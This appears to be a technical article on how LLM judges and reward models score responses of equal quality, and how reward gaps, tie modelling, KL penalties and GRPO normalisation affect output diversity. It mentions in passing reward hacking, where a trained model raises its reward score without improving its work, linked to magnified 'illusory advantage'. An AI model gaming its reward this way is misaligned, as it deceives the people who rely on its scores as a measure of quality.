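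Only the second ability helps with selection. Suppose that quality and ratings within a prompt both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of ρ and no ties. If the highest-rated response is m standard deviations above the average rating, its expected quality is ρm standard deviations above the average quality. A perfect selector would achieve m on average, so

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\rho m}{m} = \rho$$

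A correlation of .27 within prompts predicts a recovery of 27%, and GPT-5 reached 21.0%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to ties. The prediction also holds up fairly well for five judges that rated a shared sample of about 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | .87 | .70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .59 | .42 | 47.7% |
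| GPT-4.1-mini | .56 | .47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .47 | .27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .31 | .23 | 18.6% |

Every judge's scores correlated less with the reference scores within prompts than overall, but the differences between judges are much larger than that drop. GPT-5.2, the newest of the five, had a higher correlation within prompts than any of the other four had overall, so judges in general do not seem to have a fixed limit on close responses. It agreed more closely with the reference scores, but people might not agree with it equally often.

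Including responses that are easy to rank can raise any of these figures without any improvement in the judge. When Landesberg included the deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from .47 to .82, its agreement on the order of pairs from 67.6% to 88.2%, and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. The judge and its ratings of the other four responses had not changed; the figures rose because the responses now covered a wider range of quality, the reverse of range restriction.

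Developers who use best-of-N sampling usually draw all the responses from one model, so the responses are probably even closer in quality. Landesberg tested this setup with four responses per prompt from Llama 3.3 70B, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2's ratings as the reference. Recovery was only 2.2%, even though the correlation within prompts was .29. The test had 24 prompts, so the gap between the two figures may be due to chance. A larger version would be worth running because the setup resembles training.

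### When the order decides

Another weakness of pairwise judges is that the winner can change when the responses swap places. This should happen mostly on close pairs. In a simple model, the judge adds a bonus of 0.5 to whichever response comes first. If A is better than B by 0.3, A wins by 0.8 when it comes first and loses by 0.2 when it comes second. If A were better by more than 0.5, it would win in both positions.

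Many developers therefore run the judge on both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. If the judge works like the one in this example, a tie means the difference in quality is smaller than the bonus. With a large bonus, even differences that people see easily can produce a tie.

This seems to happen in search evaluation. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on passages that human assessors had graded from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. The models chose between two passages, one of which the assessors had graded higher, and saw each pair in both orders. Their two choices contradicted each other for between 24% and 45% of the pairs.

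The contradictions became more common as the passages got closer in quality, as the simple model predicts. But they also occurred in nearly a third of the pairs that included one of the best passages for a query and an irrelevant one. The models preferred the worse passage in both orders in only 4–10% of pairs. When a model gave the same answer in both orders, it was right 85–93% of the time.

Yu and colleagues interpret a contradiction as the model treating the passages as equally relevant. The model may instead detect the difference but give more weight to position. Yu and colleagues' confidence figures fit this second interpretation better than random guessing. In about 75% of the contradictory pairs, the model assigned more than 95% probability to its choice in both orders. A model that was guessing should have assigned a probability nearer to 50%.

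A related problem appeared when the models rated passages separately on the four-grade scale. They gave 45–67% of passages a higher grade than people had, mostly by calling irrelevant passages slightly or moderately relevant. This brings the grades of bad passages closer to those of good ones, which is the opposite of finding differences between equal responses. A test made up only of equal pairs would not detect this error, because a judge that always declared a tie would get a perfect score.

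The results may not carry over well to strong judges or creative writing, because the models were small and judging a passage's relevance to a query depends less on taste than judging the quality of a metaphor does. Still, the results show that researchers should report contradictory verdicts separately from ties that the judge declares.

### Reward models on similar responses

Reward models rarely produce ties because their scores aren't rounded, and presentation order doesn't matter because they score each response separately. On close pairs, their mistakes are ranking the responses wrongly or exaggerating the gap between them. Preference Proxy Evaluations, an older benchmark (Frick et al., 2024), reports accuracy on a subset of "similar" responses. The table compares this with accuracy on all pairs and on pairs where the user preferred the shorter response.

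| Grader | All pairs | Similar responses | Shorter response won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of judges | 68.6% | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 64.1% | 39.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.7% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| Baseline that favors longer responses | 59.8% | 61.3% | 6.1% |

The 13 trained reward models in the benchmark were almost as accurate on similar responses as on all pairs, averaging 60.5% and 61.0% respectively. If people had found the similar responses equally good, accuracy should have fallen sharply, because its ceiling would be near 50%. So "similar" probably doesn't mean close in quality here. For example, two solutions to a math problem can share nearly every word and still differ in whether the answer is right.

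The benchmark has only one vote per pair, so it's impossible to tell a pair on which people would split 55–45 from one on which they would split 90–10, or to calculate the highest accuracy a grader could reach. The best accuracy in the results, 68.6%, could be close to that limit or far below it. The results are evidence that these graders had no special difficulty with responses that were similar in some respect, but they provide little evidence about close pairs.

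Length is a bigger concern, because a baseline that favors the longer response was right on 61.3% of the similar pairs, more often than eight of the 13 reward models. Some reward models also seem to rely on length. Starling-RM-34B was right only 39.2% of the time when users preferred the shorter response. When two responses are equally good, no difference in quality can outweigh such a preference, so length may decide which one scores higher.

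Frick and colleagues also tested graders on questions with checkable answers. They sampled 32 responses to each question from one model, then paired right responses with wrong ones. Athene-RM-70B had the best average accuracy, 69%, and the best judge, Claude 3.5, had 68%. Claude's accuracy ranged from 86% on competition mathematics to 54% on programming. A low score is easier to interpret on these pairs because one response is right and the other wrong, even if they look very much alike. The highest possible accuracy is therefore close to 100%, and lower scores reflect grader errors.

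A grader that does poorly on individual pairs can still rank models well. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of all 29 graders and settings, at 56.6%. But ranking the 20 models that wrote the responses by its verdicts gave a Spearman correlation of .95 with the ranking from human votes. Each model appeared in roughly 1,600 pairs, enough for many of the errors to cancel out. LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the web summary of the benchmark, suggests that accuracy may be the better measure for tasks that rank individual responses, such as training, and Spearman correlation for tasks that rank models.

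Errors cancel out over many comparisons only if they don't consistently favor one model. The baseline that favors longer responses was 59.8% accurate on individual pairs, higher than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, but its ranking of models had a correlation of only .34 with the human ranking. A preference for length helps any model that consistently writes longer responses, and adding comparisons doesn't remove that advantage.

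### Answers that are equal by definition

Unlike these tests, the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 directly measures whether a reward model gives nearly equal scores to equally good responses. It uses questions like the one about rainbow colors.

Suppose a reward model scores the seven right colors from 2.6 to 4.0, and its highest score for a wrong color is 0.9, for brown. The model passes because the lowest right answer is 1.7 above brown, which is more than the 1.4 spread among the right answers. A second reward model scores the right colors from 1.5 to 4.0 and also gives brown 0.9. Its pairwise accuracy is perfect, since it scores every right answer above every wrong one. But it fails because its right answers are up to 2.5 apart, while the lowest is only 0.6 above brown.

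The comparison works for reward models with different score scales, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies both gaps by ten. But whether a model passes depends partly on the wrong answers. If the only wrong answer were "potato" instead of "brown", the gap between right and wrong answers would probably be wider, and the second model might pass with the same scores for the right colors.

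The bigger limitation is that the Ties test treats answers as equal because an answer key marks them all correct. Nobody has shown that readers value "red" and "indigo" equally as responses, though this hardly matters for a factual question. A reward model could learn to give every correct fact about the same score and still score the river metaphor much higher than the weaver metaphor. Passing the test is therefore good evidence about how a reward model scores answers to questions with several correct answers, but weaker evidence about how it scores creative writing.

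Good results on the rest of a benchmark don't show that a grader handles ties well, because it can be very good at finding the designated best response and still exaggerate the differences between equally good ones. When Landesberg applied the best-of-four test to 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, recovery was 86.7%, compared with 21.0% on the Chatbot Arena prompts.

### Which ability each test measures

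The tests differ in what counts as a close pair and in which of the three abilities they measure: recognising that two responses are equally good, ranking responses that differ slightly in quality, and predicting disagreement.

| Test | What the pairs are like | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Landesberg, separate ratings | Responses from related models | Ordering, and how often ratings tie |
| Landesberg, direct comparison | Gaps of known size in the reference scores | Ordering, including small differences |
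| Girrbach and colleagues | Not selected for closeness | Ordering, and how often ratings tie |
| Yu and colleagues | Human grades always differ | Ordering, and false ties |
| Frick and colleagues, similar responses | Similar in some respect, with one vote per pair | Ordering |
| RewardBench 2 Ties | Several right answers and some wrong ones | Recognising equality |

Nearly all of this evidence is about whether graders rank responses in the right order. The Ties subset is the only test designed to check whether equal answers get similar scores, and it uses questions with an answer key. None of the tests measures whether a grader can predict disagreement between voters. That would require enough votes on each pair to distinguish voters who are indifferent from voters who are split.

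## Reward modelling when responses are equally good

A reward model learns by adjusting its scores to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. When a label names response w the winner over response l, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is close to zero when the model gave the winner a high chance and large when it gave the winner a low one.

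### What split labels teach

Suppose many readers label the same two metaphors, and a share p of them prefer the river to the weaver. If d is the river's score minus the weaver's, the average loss on this pair is

$$L(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

A Bradley-Terry reward model can represent two responses as equally good, and evenly split labels would train it to do so. Let d be the first response's score minus the second's, and let p be the share of readers who prefer the first. The slope of the average loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, where σ is the logistic function, so the loss is smallest where σ(d) = p, or d = log(p/(1 − p)). If 55% of readers prefer the first response, the best gap is 0.2. If the labels divide evenly, the best gap is zero and the average loss is 0.69. That loss would rise to 0.81 with a gap of 1 and to 1.13 with a gap of 2, whichever response scored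 higher.

Most pairs in a training set have only one label, though, and one label can't be split between two responses. The loss on such a pair falls from 0.69 when the scores are equal to 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher and 0.007 when it scores 5 points higher, so the label always pushes the scores apart. If nothing in the text predicts which of two good metaphors wins, the pushes from different pairs mostly cancel, which keeps the gap small unless the model memorises individual labels.

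The pushes don't cancel when a cue correlates with winning. Length is the obvious candidate. In the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, a baseline that favored the longer response was right on 61.3% of similar pairs. A reward model that had learned nothing else from those pairs would score the longer response higher by log(0.613/0.387), or 0.46, on every pair, including those on which readers are evenly split.

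Developers also remove many of the labels that could correct this. They often replace several votes with the majority's choice, which makes a 3–2 vote look the same as a 5–0 vote, or discard close pairs altogether. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses, and that the developers of Qwen2 kept only the best- and worst-scoring of several samples. Both teams were preparing data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss, but computes a response's score from how much more probable the response has become since training began.

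Even ideal labels can't teach the scores to separate indifference from a split preference, since both call for d = 0.

### How reward models scored ties and disputes

Zhang and colleagues measured this in 2024 on the two human preference datasets in which they had counted disagreements. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They chose one response or a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

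To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each collection. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% respectively, an ambiguous or incomplete request to 20% and 22%, aesthetic taste to 14% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. A pair could have several causes, and the researchers agreed only moderately on which ones applied, so the percentages are rough. If some people want long answers and others want short ones, a reward model that learns "longer is better" from a narrow majority will treat a disputed preference as a general rule.

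Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each collection. They also tested two large published reward models on MultiPref. The table shows the average win probability that each Bradley-Terry model gave the response it scored higher. "Clear preference" means that no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and "tie" means that most annotators called the pair a tie.

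| Reward model | Collection | Clear preference | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% |
| Trained on all labels | MultiPref | 67% | 58% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | MultiPref | 84% | 76% |
| Trained on majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% |
| Trained on all labels | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% |

A model that scored tied responses equally would have 50% in the last column. Some excess over 50% is unavoidable, because the figure is always for the response the model scores higher, so random error in either direction raises it. Still, Skywork's 76% means it typically predicted that about three in four people would prefer one response, when most people saw no difference.

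Training on every annotator's label brought the model's predictions for ties closer to 50%, as expected from the loss, but it also made the model less confident about clear preferences. Converted back to scores, the typical gap fell from about 0.66 to 0.32 on MultiPref ties and from about 1.32 to 0.71 on clear preferences. The gap on ties was about half the gap on clear preferences both before and after, so the extra labels didn't make the model much better at telling a tie from a win.

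This is close to the direct test of score gaps that the Infinity-Chat ratings would allow, but it doesn't measure how much the scores vary when nothing relevant changes. The excess on ties could therefore be either a consistent bias or noise.

A regression model, which learns to predict the 1–5 ratings themselves, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on clear preferences, 1.22 apart on disputed pairs and 0.86 apart on ties. The gap on disputed pairs is about midway between the other two, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as akin to the gap on clear preferences. Where annotators on both sides had significant preferences, the gap was 1.34, which is closer to the gap on clear preferences than to the gap on ties.

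A second measure, AUROC, supports the researchers' interpretation. It is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers used a small score gap as a sign of strong disagreement, the ordinary reward models had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49. A prompted judge also failed to distinguish disputed pairs from clear ones. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of clear ones, compared with 42.6% of ties.

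All these graders are at least two years old. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 is newer but has no disputed pairs, so it can't confirm or overturn the result.

### Training on pairs that people find hard

An early experiment suggests that the effect of adding more close pairs to the training data depends on the mix. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used a collection of human choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. In one pair, about a road trip across the US, each summary received 11 votes. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the lowest agreement, those with the highest, a balanced range, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each.

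The model trained on low-agreement pairs was the least accurate on 1,267 held-out pairs, and the one trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall correlations, which, like Spearman correlations, compare rankings.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
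|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −.13 | .29 | .27 | .09 |
| Highest agreement | .35 | .75 | .67 | .51 |
| Range of agreement | .54 | .35 | .64 | .74 |
| Random sample | .47 | .69 | .76 | .60 |

The low-agreement set did worst on every measure, as one would expect, since a label carries almost no information about which response is better when annotators are evenly divided. The evidence for preferring a range of agreement levels to high agreement is weaker, because the model trained on a range did much better on coherence and relevance but much worse on whether a summary matched its source. Gooding and Mansoor note that the random sample had a similar mix of agreement to the balanced set, yet the two models' correlations for factual consistency were .69 and .35. If two such similar sets can produce such different results, chance could account for a good part of the other differences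 too.

They also used the reward models to train a small summarizer. The range gave the highest scores on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, and the low-agreement set gave the lowest.

Chen and colleagues later ran a related test with DPO, partly on the same Reddit collection. For summaries, they first trained a DPO model on all the pairs, then treated the pair with the smallest score gap for each post as a tie. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tied pair. In both tasks, every tied pair still had a nominal winner.

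Adding the tied pairs to the clear ones made the trained models worse at nearly every distance from the starting model. These pairs differed from the ones that showed the benefit of a range of agreement, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A pair on which two thirds of people agree is hard to judge but still gives some information about quality, whereas the closest two of 32 translations give almost none. Ordinary DPO pushes the scores of those two translations apart regardless, and half of all the pairs in the translation data were of this kind. Close pairs therefore seem to do harm when training treats them as wins, but this result doesn't show whether they would help if training treated them as ties.

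### Reward models that allow ties

In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties. They reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences and declares a tie when the difference falls below some threshold. The chances of a win and of a tie become

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B})(\theta e^{r_A} + e^{r_B})}$$

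where θ, which is at least 1, sets how common ties are. With θ = 1 there are no ties and the Bradley-Terry model returns. With θ = 3, two responses with equal scores tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. If A leads by 2, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4%, and they tie 25% of the time.

Training then minimises −log P(A beats B) for each win and −log P(tie) for each tie. The tie term is smallest when the scores are equal. A single tie label can therefore pull two scores together, which no single label can do under the Bradley-Terry loss.

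*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) works out what happens if people follow this model but must always choose a response, assuming they pick at random when they see a tie. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices learns reward gaps that are too small. The same formulas show that discarding the ties makes the gaps too large. The table shows both effects for θ = 3; the last column isn't in the paper.

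| True gap | Gap learned if ties become random choices | Gap learned if ties are discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 2.0 | 1.61 | 2.80 |

The last column depends on the tie model. Under Davidson's alternative, in which the ratio of wins to losses is the same as without ties, discarding ties changes nothing. Under either model, a true gap of zero stays at zero. Discarding ties therefore doesn't create false gaps between equal responses, but it removes the labels that would have corrected gaps created by length or some other cue.

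The experimental gains were moderate. With simulated preferences and a known true reward, the model with ties had 0.02 to 0.04 less error in its score gaps. Liu and colleagues also trained on a public dataset of human choices that has no ties, and corrected for their absence. The correction raised a very small model's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4% at the best of three settings. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 56% of the comparisons that had a winner when a Llama model judged, and in 54% when a Qwen model did.

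Liu and colleagues had Llama and Qwen mark which of the collection's roughly 160,000 pairs were equally good. Llama marked 847 and Qwen 3,553, a fourfold difference that shows how much machine-labeled ties depend on the model. The advantage of training with ties grew with the share of tied pairs and was clearest when every pair was a tie, a setting that favors a method designed for ties. Liu and colleagues had no ties marked by people, which they name as their main limitation.

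Chen and colleagues extended DPO in the same way, and also built a version based on Davidson's model. With these extensions, they could add their tied pairs without the loss of quality that occurred with ordinary DPO. Those ties also came from automatic scores.

A tie model still cannot distinguish indifference from a split preference, because it uses one θ for every pair. With θ = 3, it predicts 50% ties whenever two scores are equal. No single θ fits both pairs in the invented votes, where 68% of readers saw no difference between the responses in the indifferent pair and 4% saw none in the split pair.

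### Rewards with a spread and rewards with a meaning

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative that gives each response an average score and a spread, and treats one annotator's opinion of it as a random draw from that normal distribution. The difference between the draws for two responses predicts the label. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

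When two responses have the same average score, the spread of opinions distinguishes indifference from disagreement. Suppose the river and the weaver both average 0, and the two draws are independent. If opinions of each have a standard deviation of 0.2, the model predicts a tie 92% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1.5, it predicts a tie 19% of the time and a significant preference 24% of the time in each direction.

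On human labels, this model picked the preferred response about as accurately as a Bradley-Terry model (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref) and was better at spotting strong disagreement (AUROC of .62 against .46). A related model that predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5 reached an AUROC of .65 on HelpSteer2, where the Bradley-Terry models had .48 and .49. An AUROC of .65 means the model ranks a disputed pair above an undisputed one about two times in three. That might help reduce the number of disputed pairs in a large dataset, but it isn't reliable enough to tell whether a particular pair is disputed.

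Another approach is meant to give the score a fixed meaning. A grader is calibrated if about 80% of the responses it scores 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) asked a 26-billion-parameter model whether a solution's final answer was correct, presented the options in both orders and averaged the probabilities. They then used 1,024 labelled answers to adjust these averages, and used the adjusted probabilities as rewards to train a small Qwen model on competition mathematics.

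Training with the calibrated rewards raised the model's accuracy on a standard test from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the real answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. Rewards from an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model gave 75.5%, but the 1.3-point difference was small enough to be noise. The calibrated rewards followed the true share of correct answers more closely than the ordinary judge's rewards, with an average error of .07 against .14.

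This evidence is limited even for mathematics, because most results come from one training run and the researchers' own company built the grader. The grader was also less well calibrated on other material. When it gave code a probability above 0.9 of being correct, the code was correct 74% of the time.

The larger difficulty with open-ended prompts is that a metaphor, for example, can't be marked correct or incorrect. The natural substitute would be for the grader to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen reader prefers response A to response B, and to check that estimate against the share of readers who vote for each. A grader calibrated this way would stop exaggerating small differences, but it would need a separate probability for ties to distinguish readers who have no preference from readers who disagree about which response is better.

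### What a score gap does to the trained model

Reinforcement learning usually pursues two aims at once, a high average reward and closeness to the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage of training. The size of the penalty for moving away is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If training reached the best possible balance, the probability of a response y would be

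$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π<sub>ref</sub>(y) is its probability under the reference model, r(y) is its reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z disappears when we compare two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model writes the river and weaver responses equally often and readers like them equally, but the reward model scores the river response 0.5 higher because it is longer. With β = 0.1, the last factor is e<sup>5</sup>, so the trained model would write the river response about 148 times as often as the weaver response. The table shows this ratio for other score gaps.

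| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 490 million to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 148 to 1 | over 10<sup>21</sup> to 1 |

Small values of β are common. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the example of β = 0.001, the value that Agnihotri and Kapoor used. At that value, a score gap of 0.1 makes the better-scoring response more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as the other.

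The gap can reflect a real preference. Suppose it is 0.2 because 55% of readers prefer the river. The trained model would write the river 55% of the time with β = 1, matching the readers' preference, but 88% of the time with β = 0.1. A more accurate reward model would remove false gaps but not this exaggeration.

When two responses have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so the trained model keeps the reference model's ratio between them, whatever the value of β. Giving tied responses equal rewards therefore preserves the variety already there but can't add any. If the reference model writes nine river responses for every weaver response, the trained model does too.

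A slight preference for the familiar can make that worse. Suppose readers find both metaphors equally good but slightly prefer what they have seen before, and the reward includes 0.1 times the logarithm of the reference probability. The river's reward is then higher by 0.1 × log 9, or 0.22, which corresponds to only 55% of readers choosing it. With β = 0.1, the ratio rises from 9:1 to 81:1.

Reversing the KL penalty reduces the river's advantage over the weaver but doesn't remove it. The KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the usual penalty measures it from the trained model to the reference. The reversed penalty punishes the trained model more for abandoning responses that the reference model gives. In the first example, with a gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, GX-Chen and colleagues' solution for the reversed penalty favours the river by about 10 to 1 instead of 148 to 1, which still gives it 91%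 of the responses. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this penalty also concentrates the probability on one strategy when the gap is large enough relative to β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes, more reassuringly, that the usual penalty prevents collapse. Its proof shows that every response the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. This is correct and consistent with all the figures above, since 1 in 149 is above zero. At that rate, though, a user who asks for a metaphor a few times will probably see only metaphors about rivers.

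Two remedies change the training objective. In the first, GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for "good" and adjust the reward of every response above it so that all of them end up equally likely. If the reference model writes nine river responses for every weaver response and β = 0.1, the weaver response gets a bonus of 0.22. This method creates variety rather than only preserving it, but it still relies on the reward model to separate good responses from bad ones. If a bad response scores above the threshold, it gets a larger bonus the rarer it is.

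*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each reward by the response's current probability. Without a penalty, this makes the response probabilities proportional to their rewards. Scores of 1.4 and 1.2 would give the river a probability of 54%, but adding 10 to both would give it 50.4%, even though the two sets of scores are equivalent under the Bradley-Terry model. The method therefore needs rewards with a meaningful zero, which ordinary reward models don't provide.

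### How normalising rewards magnifies small gaps

Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. In its original form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the response's probability up or down.

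Four good metaphors written for one prompt might receive rewards of .70, .71, .72 and .73, while four answers to another prompt might receive 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| .70, .71, .72, .73 | .715 | .0112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.12 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The advantages are identical, although the gaps in the second group are 100 times as large. If a reward model gave all good metaphors nearly the same score, the division would scale the small differences back up and remove the benefit. The only exception is an exact tie among all the responses, which makes every advantage zero.

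Dividing the rewards by a number has the same effect on the best balance as multiplying β by that number. For the metaphors, a nominal β of 0.1 becomes about 0.001. A gap of 0.03 between the first and last metaphor would lead to a ratio of 1.35 to 1 without the division. Dividing by the standard deviation, held at its starting value, would raise the ratio to about 450 billion to 1. Real training stops long before that, but the calculation shows that the division favours a larger ratio.

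*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports this problem in text-to-image models. Reward models often gave nearly identical scores to similar images generated from the same prompt, and the division then magnified tiny differences into large advantages. The paper calls this "illusory advantage" and links it to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without improving its work. It proposes rewarding images for winning pairwise comparisons instead. This avoids clustered scores, but a judge that always picks a winner can just as easily produce differences among equal responses.

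*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) proves that the divided advantage is a biased estimate of the true advantage and can greatly overstate it. It suggests, among other things, dropping prompts whose responses all get similar rewards. For an open-ended prompt with many equally good answers, this would preserve the reference model's variety. A simpler choice is not to divide, which is how Agnihotri and Kapoor trained their text model. A difference of .01 between two calibrated rewards therefore stayed at .01.

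### What experiments have measured

The ratios above describe the best balance between reward and penalty, which actual training may never approach. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the theory on small artificial problems where training could get close to that balance. In one problem, the response with a reward of 1.0 was rarer under the reference model than another with a reward of 0.75. The formula predicts that the trained model will switch from favoring the common response to favoring the better one at β = 0.13, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. In another problem, two responses had equal rewards, and the trained model never favored the rarer one.

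Language models are a less exact test. GX-Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reinforcement learning improved quality and reduced diversity. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the web summary of the conference version, reports that adjusting the rewards of good responses made language models' outputs more diverse with no loss of quality. This is good evidence that the target set by the rewards affects variety. It doesn't show how much of the lost variety came from false gaps in reward, because the adjustment both removes gaps between good responses and evens out the reference model's tendencies.

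A tied pair should keep the ratio it had under the reference model, so training on data with more ties should keep a model closer to the reference model. Chen and colleagues found that it did, even with ordinary DPO. The effect was stronger in translation, where half the pairs were ties, than in summarization, where far fewer were. However, a model that stays close to the reference model doesn't necessarily produce varied responses, and in ordinary DPO, staying close came with worse performance.

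The mathematics experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor shows that real training can remain far from its theoretical end point. With β = 0.001, the formula suggests there should be almost no variety after training. Yet the trained model solved 76.8% of problems on an average attempt and 88.4% in at least one of four attempts, so its attempts at the same problem still often differed. Before training, the figures were 72.2% and 85.2%. The run lasted only 100 steps, and the test measures whether answers are right, so the result is weak evidence of variety in wording or ideas.

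In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues observed that generated images became more alike in the later stages of GRPO training. They attribute this partly to rewarding each image for its own quality without regard to how it differs from the others.

That explanation doesn't require the reward model to make mistakes. The average reward is the same for 100 copies of one excellent metaphor as for 100 different, equally excellent ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces the loss of variety to this property of the goal and treats the penalty as only offsetting it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a related effect for training in which every valid answer earns the same reward. The ideal model would give only valid answers and keep all their variety, but a real network may not be able to do both. Among the models the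 network can represent, those that give the fewest invalid answers tend to repeat a few safe ones, and a small β favors those models. The paper calls this a qualitative prediction, and it would hold even if the reward model scored every tie perfectly.

The similarity that Jiang and colleagues found across 25 models also limits what false gaps can explain. If each reward model made its own random errors, one company's model would repeatedly produce rivers and another's weavers. Each model would be repetitive, but they wouldn't resemble one another unless the errors happened to coincide. A shared bias could explain the resemblance, such as a preference for length or familiar phrasing that many reward models pick up from similar data. Similar reference models could also explain it, because equal rewards would preserve the tendencies they have in common.

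Researchers could separate these causes by training copies of one language model with two different reward models. Both reward models would rank clearly unequal responses equally well, but they would differ in the score gaps they give to equally good responses. If the copies ended up equally repetitive, these false gaps would matter little. Repeating the experiment from a reference model with more varied responses would show how much of the repetition was there before training with the reward model.

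## Benchmark design when responses are close

Pairs of responses that are close in quality are a problem for two kinds of benchmark. A leaderboard ranks models by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of other models. A judge benchmark ranks judges by how often they pick the response labeled as better. In both cases, the designer has to decide how much a wrong verdict on a close pair matters.

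### The case that close pairs matter little

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that errors on close pairs do little damage to a ranking. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and one response is truly better than another by a gap of Δ. The log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts then differ by exactly that gap:

$$\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta$$

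Replacing the expected verdict with the opposite one therefore subtracts Δ from the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model accounts for the verdicts. If 55% of readers prefer the river metaphor to the weaver, Δ is 0.2. If 95% prefer the river to a garbled sentence, Δ is about 3, so one flipped verdict on that pair lowers the log-likelihood about as much as 15 flips on the close pair.

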